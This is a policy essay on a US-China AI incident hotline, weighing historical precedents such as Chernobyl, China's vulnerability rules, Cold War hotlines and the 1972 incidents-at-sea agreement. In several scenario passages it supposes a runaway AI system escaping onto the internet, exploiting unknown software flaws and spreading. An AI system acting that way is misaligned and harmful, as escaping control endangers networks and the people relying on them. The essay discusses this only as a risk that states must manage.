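China's rules on software flaws show how a safety report can end up with an intelligence service. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Often there is no fix yet, and until there is one, a hacker who knows about the flaw can use it to break in.

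Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry then has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners can read them in its database. The partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

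That is good evidence of access, but the evidence of use is less direct. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a "likely" cause, though Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) stated flatly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. In leaked files from a Chinese security firm, described by Insurance Journal (2025), employees discuss a request to the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at a hacking competition.

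The reports didn't reach the people who needed them. The emergency team's public database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that complied with the rule told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports about its own products in return. An American official could fear that an AI hotline would work the same way, with Washington sending reports and Beijing only collecting them. Because serious AI incidents are rare, it could take years to tell whether Beijing was hiding accidents or had none to report.

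The Cyberspace Administration of China, which helped write the 2021 rule, is one of the two agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggest for the Chinese end of an AI incident channel. They like its technical skill and closeness to the leadership. A prudent American sender would assume that the agency would pass American messages to state security, though its role in the rule doesn't prove that it would.

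The comparison is limited because a report of an unfixed software flaw is almost a weapon, whereas an AI notification can usually leave out how the system broke in and list only what to block. The sender can't leave this out if a runaway AI system is exploiting an unknown flaw in software that both countries use, because the receiver needs to know which software to protect. The sender could wait and include a fix with the notification. But by one estimate that Cary and Del Rosso cite, fixes took about nine days in 2018 and 2019, which is far too long if the system is spreading.

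### Silence after Chernobyl

Skeptics also expect Beijing to lie. Michael Lucci predicted in KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Bessent Proposes AI Alert System With China* (2026) that if a Chinese AI agent went rogue, officials would "pretend it is not their fault and lie about it". The obvious precedent is the Soviet government's response to the Chernobyl accident in 1986, though that government at first said nothing.

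A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April. American cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* folder show how other governments found out. Automatic stations in Sweden recorded higher radiation on Sunday, but nobody checked the readings until Monday morning, around the time workers at a Swedish power station also noticed the increase. That afternoon Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident, and their contacts said they had no information, which may have been true of those officials. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident that evening, and Washington learned of it from the announcement.

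The Soviets then gave away information when their embassy in Stockholm asked the Swedish nuclear inspectorate how to put out a reactor fire. The embassy could not give any details, but the Swedes worked out that the reactor's graphite was probably burning and referred the Soviets to British experts who had dealt with such a fire in the 1950s. Swedish scientists had meanwhile concluded from particles in the air that the core was badly damaged and might have melted.

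On Tuesday Soviet television said that radiation levels had "stabilized", without giving a level. The Foreign Ministry confirmed that it had closed Kyiv to diplomats and journalists, but Intourist, the state travel agency, told the American embassy that it didn't consider Kyiv dangerous and was still taking tourists there.

These statements didn't fool the Swedes, who had their own detectors, but they were more convincing to people who had none. An American television correspondent who met travelers arriving in Moscow from Kyiv that morning found them unconcerned about the accident, and some had not heard of it. Silence also made true statements harder to believe. Soviet television correctly reported that two people had died during the accident, but by then the news agency UPI was sending out a story that put the dead at over 2,000.

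Soviet leaders knew more about the cause of the Chernobyl accident than they admitted. By July the Politburo knew that the reactor's design was at fault as well as the staff, according to documents in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). In August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mostly to blame. A government reporting an AI accident would have a similar reason to blame an engineer's mistake, because a flaw in the model would affect every copy its companies had sold.

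An AI accident is also easier to hide than a reactor fire because it sends no radioactive cloud across the border. If a system escapes onto the internet, its activity may look like ordinary criminal hacking.

### What the 1986 convention asks for

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. Each state must have a contact point available at all times and, as far as practicable, answer follow-up questions promptly.

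The list of required information is a fairly good model for limiting what a sender gives away. It covers the time and place, the facility, what escaped, the weather, the expected spread and the protective measures taken. The sender must also give the known or assumed cause, but only where it is relevant to material crossing the border. The sender can mark information as confidential and has to report only what it knows at the time. An AI version might require the sender to report which networks the system has reached, how it is likely to behave and what traffic to block, but not how the company trained it.

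The convention does less to prevent concealment. The state that had the accident judges whether the danger reaches other states, and states "may" report lesser accidents but don't have to. The convention sets no penalty for staying silent, and a state can opt out of binding arbitration when it joins.

### The cyber line to Moscow in October 2016

No such treaty existed when the Soviet Union stayed silent in 1986, but by 2016 Washington and Moscow had a channel for cyber incidents. Under a 2013 agreement, their computer emergency teams could exchange technical information about suspicious activity that seemed to come from the other's territory. Formal inquiries went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange arms control notifications.

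On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration used the channel to warn Russia about interfering in the vote. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no earlier use of the channel and counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of which had any substance. The Americans mentioned the scanning of state election systems and then sent technical information about the hacking. Moscow denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

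The American message gave away intelligence. A Russian officer could compare the technical information with his own side's operations to see which ones the Americans had found and, perhaps more usefully, guess which ones they had missed.

The Russian denial sent over the line, on the other hand, was a false reassurance that does not seem to have misled anybody in the White House. On 7 October, American intelligence agencies had publicly blamed the Russian government for stealing emails, and President Putin had already denied everything to President Obama in person in September.

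The warning was the last of at least five, so nobody can isolate its effect. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, thought the warnings had deterred Russia from doing more, and her deputy, Avril Haines, thought Obama's message to Putin had helped stop the Russians from manipulating the vote itself. But Russian military intelligence hackers were still looking for weaknesses on county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida in October. Days before the election, and so probably after the message of 31 October, they sent over 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organizations in Florida.

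Rice told the committee that the administration had seen no sign of further hacking before the election. Any false reassurance American officials took that autumn came more from gaps in their own intelligence than from anything Moscow wrote.

The channel was also a poor fit for the message. Electrospaces argues in *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) that the two governments had created it for intrusions that one side might mistake for a deliberate attack, but Washington was complaining about operations it considered deliberate. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" and set no clear consequences. Rice used the line because the Russians often objected that Washington was bypassing official channels. Using it didn't help much, and Putin's spokesman afterwards played it down as an "ordinary" line, according to VOA's *Kremlin*.

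The exchange stayed confidential for seven weeks at most. By 19 December American officials had described the message to NBC, and NBC Philadelphia published part of it.

### Punishment for reporting

A government can suffer for telling the truth. On 25 November 2021, South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases announced it had found a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong detected it at about the same time, according to the African Union. Within two days, several countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

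South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing", according to The Wire. The foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, was worried about the damage to families, tourism and business, according to SAnews' *SA engaging countries imposing travel bans* (2021). World Health Organization officials warned that bans could deter countries from reporting future variants, The Washington Times reported (2021). This case can't confirm that prediction, because South Africa had already reported the variant when it suffered the bans. But it does show that the country with the best detection can look like the source of the problem.

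A government deciding whether to report an AI accident would expect similar losses. Other countries might ban its models, customers might leave its companies, and a rival might use the report to justify new export controls. Suppose these losses would total 10 units. If the government stays silent and others find out, it suffers the same losses plus a further loss for hiding the accident. When discovery is 90 percent likely, as it might be with a radioactive cloud, a further loss of just over 1 unit makes reporting the better choice, but when discovery is only 20 percent likely, the further loss has to be more than 40.

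Other governments can change this calculation. If reporting also brought technical help worth 6, which a silent government would not get, the further loss at 20 percent would need to be only a little over 10. Other governments could also promise not to use a notification as grounds for export controls. But they can't promise to do nothing, since a country that learns that a foreign model is attacking its networks should cut the model off. The most they can reasonably offer is to lift the restrictions once engineers have fixed the problem.

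Companies face a similar choice when they decide what to tell their own governments. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Where reporting is voluntary, a company that expects its report to reach Beijing, and perhaps the newspapers, has a good reason to tell its government less. A hotline could therefore do harm even if every message on it were honest, because Washington would know less about its own companies' accidents.

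### What limits on the channel can prevent

Elmgren and Koh would address most of these fears by restricting what the channel carries. They rule out any exchange of intelligence, and their template could draw on existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Thresholds would also reduce the number of messages. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, want triggers that identify the incidents requiring countries to coordinate.

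A template would help a good deal with the message about the shipping companies. Beijing needs to know which traffic to block and that copies may exist, but not when the engineers noticed the breakout. No template could hide that an American company had a model capable of breaking out, though, if the breakout is what the message reports.

Elmgren and Koh's ban on arguments about attribution would protect a secretive government only if its officials refused every question about whose system it was. If they said "not ours" whenever that was true and otherwise declined to comment, declining would amount to admitting the system was theirs. But a frightened receiver wants to know whose system it is more than anything else, and a Chinese duty officer with advance permission to say whether a system was Chinese would break the rule by answering.

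Their rule excluding hostile acts by states would have kept the 2016 exchange off the line. The rule is much better at keeping out honest accusations than deception, because an attacker can describe its attack as a malfunction, which is the sort of event the channel is for.

The main protection against lies is to check what the other side says. Sweden could do that in 1986 with air samples it had no need to keep secret. Intelligence on a rival's AI systems would usually be secret, and the person on the line might not have seen it. Under the 2013 agreement, the White House cybersecurity coordinator held the American end of a separate voice line to Moscow. In 2016 the White House kept that official out of the meetings on Russian interference, and away from the most sensitive intelligence, until after the election. An official who does have the intelligence may hesitate to contradict a lie,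 because that could show the rival how Washington knew.

A lie can also harm the liar when it is exposed, and a written denial is easy to quote later. In July 2018 American prosecutors indicted Russian intelligence officers over operations of the kind that Moscow had denied. But it is hard to find any penalty that Russia suffered for the denial itself. The sanctions of December 2016 were for the interference, and Moscow would hardly have escaped them by confessing. Exposure should matter more after a real accident, when the government could have admitted the truth and received some sympathy.

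Godek and Elmgren propose joint reviews in which people from industry would take part through the working groups. A review gives each side a set time to compare the other's account with what it has since found out. Engineers would also use the reviews to ask for logs and causes, so the more useful a review was for detecting lies, the more secrets it would probably reveal.

The best rule for deciding what to send may come from a skeptic, the Republican senator Jim Banks. In a letter published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he rejected arms control deals with China because of its "long history of deception", but thought it worth discussing any AI policy that the United States would want to adopt alone, even knowing that China might cheat. A warning about a stolen model that is attacking both countries passes this test, because Americans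 gain if China blocks attacks that run through its networks, even if Beijing never sends a warning back. A report of a near miss in an American laboratory probably fails it, unless Beijing reports its own near misses too.

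## Whether routine contact builds habits that hold in a crisis

Senator Banks's test measures only a message's value on the day it is sent, not the practice officials get from exchanging it. A report of a near miss may teach the receiver little about AI, but officials on each side have to write it, translate it and find the right person to read it. Proponents expect them to get better at this with repetition. That is the idea behind the "habit of talking" that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, called for as the September 2026 summit ended.

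Their reply to the skeptics works as a chain:

1. Officials who deal with each other regularly know whom to call.
2. Over time they agree on terms and procedures.
3. In an emergency, messages therefore arrive sooner and the receiver understands them better.

The chain also assumes that the contact is still running when the emergency comes. Most of the counterevidence is about that assumption.

### What the hourly tests on the Moscow line taught

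Operators have practiced on the hotline between Moscow and Washington more than on any other. They test it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones, often with passages of literature chosen to avoid giving offense. By the outbreak of the Six-Day War in June 1967, they had sent roughly 33,000 test messages.

The equipment worked very well that week, but the people did less well. The operators gave Johnson the wrong form of address for Kosygin. Defense Secretary McNamara later recalled being surprised to learn, when the first Soviet message came in, that the line ended in the Pentagon and not at the White House. Exchanging passages of Shakespeare as test messages trains operators to send text, but it doesn't teach a cabinet member where the line ends.

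Tests on the Defense Telephone Link were a poor guide to how Chinese staff would handle a sensitive call. In a useful drill for an AI incident channel, one government could report a fictional theft of model weights, and the duty officer at the other end would have to get a reply from someone with the authority to give one.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers after 2022

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers come closer to what proponents want, because their routine messages carry real information. Since 1988, watch officers in Washington and Moscow have sent each other standard forms about missiles, bombers and inspections. Under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years, or nearly six a day.

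Then relations collapsed over Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and soon stopped sending the treaty's notifications, and the United States stopped most of its own that June. But Russia said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and American sensors can detect a launch but can't identify what the missile is carrying. The Kremlin's spokesman said an automatic warning had gone to the Americans thirty minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice through the risk reduction channel.

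I think this is the proponents' best piece of evidence. The two governments were close to open hostility, yet a prepared message still went through an office that both sides kept staffed. The message did not make the war less violent. The Institute for Security and Technology had concluded in 2022 that crisis lines between nuclear powers had neither tempered nor resolved the war, though they might still limit escalation.

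The warning is weaker evidence that *frequent* contact helps, because it came about twenty months after Russia stopped the daily traffic. An agreed form and a standing duty to send it may matter more than how often the two offices write to each other. Russia could also give thirty minutes' notice because it knew about the launch in advance. A government whose AI system has escaped would not have that time.

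New START expired in February 2026. The launch agreement doesn't depend on it, so the centers still have a purpose, but the watch officers will not get their daily practice back without a new treaty. If a launch warning is late or garbled in the next few years, that would suggest the practice mattered.

Elmgren and Koh would model the staffing on the American center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Their AI version would also have a diplomat as director, but its deputy would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that someone on staff could follow a technical report.

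### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes at an American carrier, killing its whole crew. Four years later, the two governments signed an agreement that required captains to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, banned simulated attacks, and required the navies to meet every year to review violations.

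People usually cite a drop in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats this figure from another writer. He adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 without a serious incident.

A fall of 60 percent is large, but relations were generally improving in those years, and two navies that had already decided to stop risking collisions would have behaved better with or without a yearly meeting. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian who spoke at the Wilson Center, thinks the agreement did not ease tension but "merely changed the form of confrontation". Its American supporters could accept that description, since they had wanted fewer collisions.

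The years when relations got worse are more informative, because a general thaw can't explain what happened then. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations around one of its ships in the Barents Sea. The Navy's chief considered postponing the May review. Winkler (2022) describes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* how a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was where the Navy could seek redress for violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but skipped the lavish social program.

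A harder case came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. Washington protested through the procedure in the agreement. The American fleet commander, Admiral Foley, summed up the message as "Cut it out," and the Soviets stopped the harassment, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

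Winkler, the agreement's historian, is clearly fond of it, and his witnesses are mostly the officers who ran it. But their claims are fairly specific. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said the Soviets stopped particular kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. The reviews continued until 1985, when Washington delayed one by six months over the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

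Privacy is part of the explanation. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes how the Americans stamped papers for the reviews as being for American and Soviet eyes only. In that setting, a Soviet admiral could admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. Another part is that the Soviet navy enjoyed having its own relationship with the US Navy, which the Red Army did not have.

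Personal trust helped too, though it could rest on very little. Before the first review in 1973, an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. The American admiral, John Weinel, falsely told his counterpart that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

The agreement can't show what contact does by itself, because it combined contact with rules. An American officer could say that a Soviet captain had broken a particular rule, which was much easier to discuss than whether the Soviet Union was behaving aggressively. The AI channel agreed in September 2026 has no rules of conduct. The reviews have also become less effective. Moss, of the US Naval War College, writes in another article for the U.S. Naval Institute that they have lapsed for several years at a time. The two navies held one in July 2017, and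 four months later a Russian fighter flew within fifty feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

### The maritime talks with China

The American and Chinese defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It borrowed the private yearly review from the Soviet model but left out the system of signals. It had no rules for ships and nothing on communication in a crisis. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a study for Congress, calls it an arrangement for "talk about talking".

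Admiral Joseph Prueher's experience was an unusually direct test of whether it helps to know whom to call. He commanded American forces in the Pacific during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. The next year, a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking at the time, and he answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." An American military magazine concluded that he would have the number in another such crisis. In 2001, he was ambassador in Beijing and had better contacts than almost any other American official, but he still couldn't get through after the Hainan collision.

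The maritime talks dealt with the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September and another in Beijing in December, but they did not prevent further confrontations. At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, after the *Impeccable* affair and several close interceptions, the Americans complained about dangerous maneuvers. The Chinese officers denied that an accident was possible and said that American operations would be to blame for another collision.

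The people at that meeting understood one another. Kan reports an assessment that the incidents come from competing interests, since the Chinese military is trying to push American forces farther from China's coast. Pedrozo contrasts China with the Soviet Union. Moscow had a global navy and wanted free movement at sea as much as Washington did, while Beijing disputes what foreign forces may do within 200 nautical miles of China. He adds that fishing boats and law enforcement vessels did most of the harassing between 2005 and 2009, and that a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't have covered them.

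In 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministries added written rules for encounters at sea, and the next year they added rules for encounters in the air, but confrontations continued. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, believed Chinese pilots were following orders. If he was right, more meetings between officers can't do much to change the pilots' behavior.

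Political disputes have repeatedly interrupted the talks. Beijing suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and there was no full annual session in 2011. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing broke off the maritime talks for more than a year and a half. They restarted in Hawaii in April 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024). The previous meeting had been in December 2021.

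The US-China military maritime talks are now running on schedule. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) hosted a session in Honolulu in November 2025, and the two sides met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington in early November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the Chinese military's own account of the Shanghai session, lists the subjects discussed and mentions no result. Meetings held while Trump and Xi are getting along are little evidence about what would happen if they weren't.

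Winkler blames the breaks partly on the level of the agreement. The 1972 text bound the two governments, but the 1998 one bound only two ministries, and China's leaders have not hesitated to order their ministry to stop. By that standard the AI channel is better placed, since both leaders endorsed it. But their endorsement protects it mainly from indifferent ministries, and Xi could still suspend it himself.

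### Lines that governments cut on purpose

The lines between North and South Korea are evidence that daily use does not make a line sturdy. There are more than forty, the oldest dating from 1971, and several exist for daily calls. North Korea has cut them at least eight times since 1976, usually in protest, for example against American–South Korean military exercises. On 11 March 2013 South Korean officials called at nine in the morning and nobody answered. The cut of February 2016 lasted until January 2018, and in April 2023 the North stopped answering again.

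The routine calls even made the line more useful for protest. Because the South Koreans called every day, they and the newspapers noticed at once when the line went silent. A line used only twice a year can go dead without anybody caring. If proponents get the constant traffic they want on an AI channel, each government will also be able to protest by stopping it.

North Korea did, however, keep a border telephone line to the American-led United Nations Command. In October 2024, before sealing the roads and railways to the South and fortifying the border, its army told the Americans by phone message, saying it wanted to avoid misjudgment and an accidental clash. Russia made a similar choice when it dropped the treaty notifications and kept the launch warnings. Both governments gave up contact that the other side valued and kept the messages that protected their own side. An AI notification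 that helps the sender, such as "this system is out of our control, please don't treat it as an attack", has a fair chance of surviving for the same reason, but a monthly exchange about testing methods probably doesn't.

In August 2022, China cancelled three sets of defense talks, including the maritime ones, and suspended cooperation in five civilian areas, including climate and drug control. So the civilian hosts that Elmgren and Koh prefer would have offered little protection then. They also point out that Beijing never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, though cancelling the talks around it was enough to make it effectively unusable.

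A channel that is open most of the time can still be closed during most crises. Suppose a channel is closed in one month out of ten, and a crisis is ten times as likely in those months because the quarrel that closes the channel also causes crises. The channel would then be closed for 53 percent of crises. That kind of assumption seems about right for a quarrel over Taiwan. But a criminal can steal a model, or a system can escape from a test, whether relations are good or bad. If such accidents come at random, the channel would be closed for only one in ten of them. This is a good reason to expect more from routine contact in AI accidents than in military confrontations, at least until a government suspects that the accident was an attack.

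### What is left after a suspension

The shared vocabulary survives a break in talks best because it is written down. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) reported that when the maritime talks resumed in 2024, the delegations went back to reviewing how well each side was following the 2014 rules. They didn't have to renegotiate them. But AI terms will go out of date faster than naval ones. Warships changed little between 2014 and 2024, while a definition of a dangerous AI model could easily be outdated after a twenty-month break.

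Personal contacts are easily lost when contact is suspended. If officials on both sides serve for thirty months, a twenty-month suspension leaves only a third of them in post and only about one in nine pairs of counterparts intact. Purges and elections increase turnover further. China had three defense ministers in 2023. This is a reason to write down procedures and telephone numbers by office rather than by name, and to have outgoing officials introduce their successors.

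Knowledge of who makes decisions in the other capital goes out of date when the government there is reorganized. On AI, there may not be much to know yet. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution that can evaluate models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. Regular meetings could help even if they build no trust, because each government would have to choose whom to send.

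Permission to talk ends when contact is suspended, so a Chinese duty officer with the right number and the right form still can't reply until the leadership lets him. The proponents' argument is therefore strongest on whether messages are understood and weakest on whether they arrive quickly. Authorizing officers in advance to acknowledge messages would speed up communication more than another year of meetings would.

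### A dialogue modeled on the maritime talks

Godek and Elmgren want to build the habit through a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, adapted from the maritime talks. Each government would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce these parts in phases. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain regular, narrow talks that both sides find useful.

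The maritime record only partly supports the claim that routine contact builds habits that hold in a crisis. Those talks were regular and narrow for long stretches, and Beijing still dropped them when it wanted to punish Washington, although both sides later came back. I think the Soviet agreement is the better model for content. The post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose look much like the naval reviews of the 1980s. They would work better if the two governments first agreed on a few things that neither should do, such as failing to warn the victims of a runaway system, because complaints could then refer to a specific commitment.

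The proposal's order of work makes sense, since shared definitions would outlast a quarrel even if the meetings didn't. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because the two governments' 2024 AI meeting in Geneva stalled without the right mix.

The hardest design question is how closely to tie the dialogue to the emergency channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest placing notification within the dialogue or next to it, which gives the duty officers practice and lets them get to know their counterparts. But after 2022 it is easy to imagine Beijing cancelling the dialogue to protest against an arms sale, and the channel ending with it. It would be safer to give the channel its own short agreement, as the launch warnings have, so that a government could leave the dialogue without ending the warnings. The dialogue's members could still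 train the people who run the channel.

### Whether unofficial talks would do

Track 2 dialogues offer some of the same benefits without an official hotline. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since October 2019, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl said at a Brookings (2025) event. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in a different dialogue in Thailand, told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that they are meant for candid discussions that officials might not be able to have.

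Unofficial talks can begin almost at once. In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing with scholars, officials and companies how humans might lose control of AI systems. One of them presented a method for spotting warning signs, adapted from intelligence work. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) says the researchers tested frameworks and built relationships on the trip to prepare quietly for official dialogue. That covers much of the first two steps in the proponents' chain. A glossary that two groups of scholars have debated for a year is probably better than one that officials draft quickly, and it remains available if official talks are suspended.

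Unofficial experts change jobs too. Elmgren himself took over the international strategy team at IAPS in 2026 because its previous head had left for the British government's AI Security Institute. The experts' knowledge is also of little use in a crisis if the duty officer has never met them or read their work.

Unofficial contacts also lack authority. A professor in Beijing can't confirm that a system belongs to the Chinese military, and would take a serious personal risk by trying. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, calls such talks valuable but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments. The scare of 2020 supports his view, since unofficial contacts could pass on Beijing's fears but it took General Milley's call to answer them.

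## Whether hotlines replace binding agreements or prepare the way for them

A president can commit a government, unlike a professor in a Track 2 dialogue. Some critics of the September 2026 summit think Trump and Xi used that power for a hotline when the danger required limits on AI itself. Proponents reply that two governments that can't yet agree on limits have to start with something smaller.

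If the channel really takes the place of a binding agreement, it has to do so in some particular way. Four are plausible, and each would leave traces:

| How the channel could replace limits | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Leaders take the credit and stop | They drop a limit they had been considering and point to the channel when asked why |
| Negotiating time runs out | Officials who were working on limits move over to the channel |
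| Public pressure falls | After the announcement, campaigns lose supporters and legislators drop their bills |
| One side sells its participation | The other side loosens chip controls, say, and then has less to offer for a real limit |

### Evidence from the 2026 summit

Limits on AI were under discussion that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the leading AI companies wanted the government to step in because none of them could credibly slow down alone, and that some experts suggested a deal like nuclear arms control. But both governments had rejected the idea of a slowdown before the leaders met. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate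 "fear-mongering".

So Trump and Xi did not give up a limit in exchange for the channel. A skeptic could still suspect that Bessent proposed the channel six days later to make the refusal look better. The dates fit, but the two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, before the companies made their request. Some politicians may also be satisfied with a vague agreement. Senator Lankford told Semafor in May that he wanted talks about parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement".

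The channel seems to have taken little of anyone's time. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He, with no standing technical body. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that more than seven weeks after the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, so one set of talks did not crowd out the other. Asia Society does expect Bessent's small staff to be stretched. But nobody is drafting an AI treaty, and the trade negotiations, which Bessent also leads, compete for his attention far more than such a treaty does.

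Public pressure didn't obviously fall either. On the Wednesday of the summit, lawmakers including Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, made further demands three days after the summit, and after the November midterm elections it declared that its movement was winning. Campaigners would claim this whether or not it was true, so polls taken before and after the announcement would be better evidence.

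Advocates of a pause or a treaty seem not to have attacked the channel as a distraction. During the summit, the institute's president listed four demands in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), including licensing and a halt to AI that improves itself, but did not mention the channel. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* treats talks between the two governments as a step toward a treaty. Yang comes closest to the complaint. He thinks AI spreads more like a pathogen than a missile, through models that anyone can download, so the hotline takes the place of a real early-warning system rather than of a treaty.

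There is better evidence that Beijing seeks concessions in return for taking part, though it predates the summit. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to explain the risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge in their IAPS proposal for an incident channel that Beijing has also sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal, but the leaders extended their trade truce by two months at the summit. Nothing public ties the extension to the channel, but Bessent and He handled both subjects, so outsiders would struggle to detect an unwritten exchange.

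### How large the effect would have to be

Someone who thinks a treaty is possible has reason to worry about a hotline that makes it even slightly less likely. Suppose a treaty that limits dangerous AI would be worth a hundred times as much as the hotline. The hotline then does net harm if it lowers the chance of a treaty by more than one percentage point. A small loss of momentum could do that if the chance is 30 percent. But if the chance is only half a percent, losing all of it would offset just half of the hotline's value.

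The same arithmetic helps the proponents. If the hotline raises the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, its value doubles. So the argument depends less on how useful the hotline is than on guesses about how likely a treaty is and whether the hotline makes one more or less likely. After the refusals of 14 September, the chance of a treaty in the next year or two looks small, which makes the claim that hotlines replace treaties weaker now than it would be if a serious accident changed the leaders' minds.

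### What followed the Cold War hotlines

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is fairly weak evidence that hotlines prepare the way for binding agreements. Proponents point out that the two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and a ban on most nuclear tests on 5 August. But the two sides had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and Kennedy announced the final round of talks ten days before the hotline agreement. The line opened on 30 August, after the test ban was signed, so no message on it could have helped the negotiators.

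McGuire attributes both agreements to the Cuban missile crisis, which gave each side "a visceral sense of responsibility". He overstates slightly when he says nuclear talks produced nothing before the crisis, since both countries had signed the 1959 treaty banning nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Still, their shared fear is a better explanation than the hotline for what followed in the summer of 1963.

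The test ban is a better example for the skeptics than the hotline. It prohibited tests in the air, underwater and in space, which had been spreading radioactive fallout, but allowed them underground. Once the fallout stopped, much of the public lost interest. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing for decades, and governments did not finish a treaty against all tests until 1996. That treaty has never entered into force. But talks on a full ban had already failed before the partial one was agreed. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to catch hidden underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

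People stopped worrying because the partial ban removed the harm they had noticed. A hotline does not reassure the public in this way, because it leaves AI systems unchanged. It could do so only if it worked so well that it kept most accidents out of the news.

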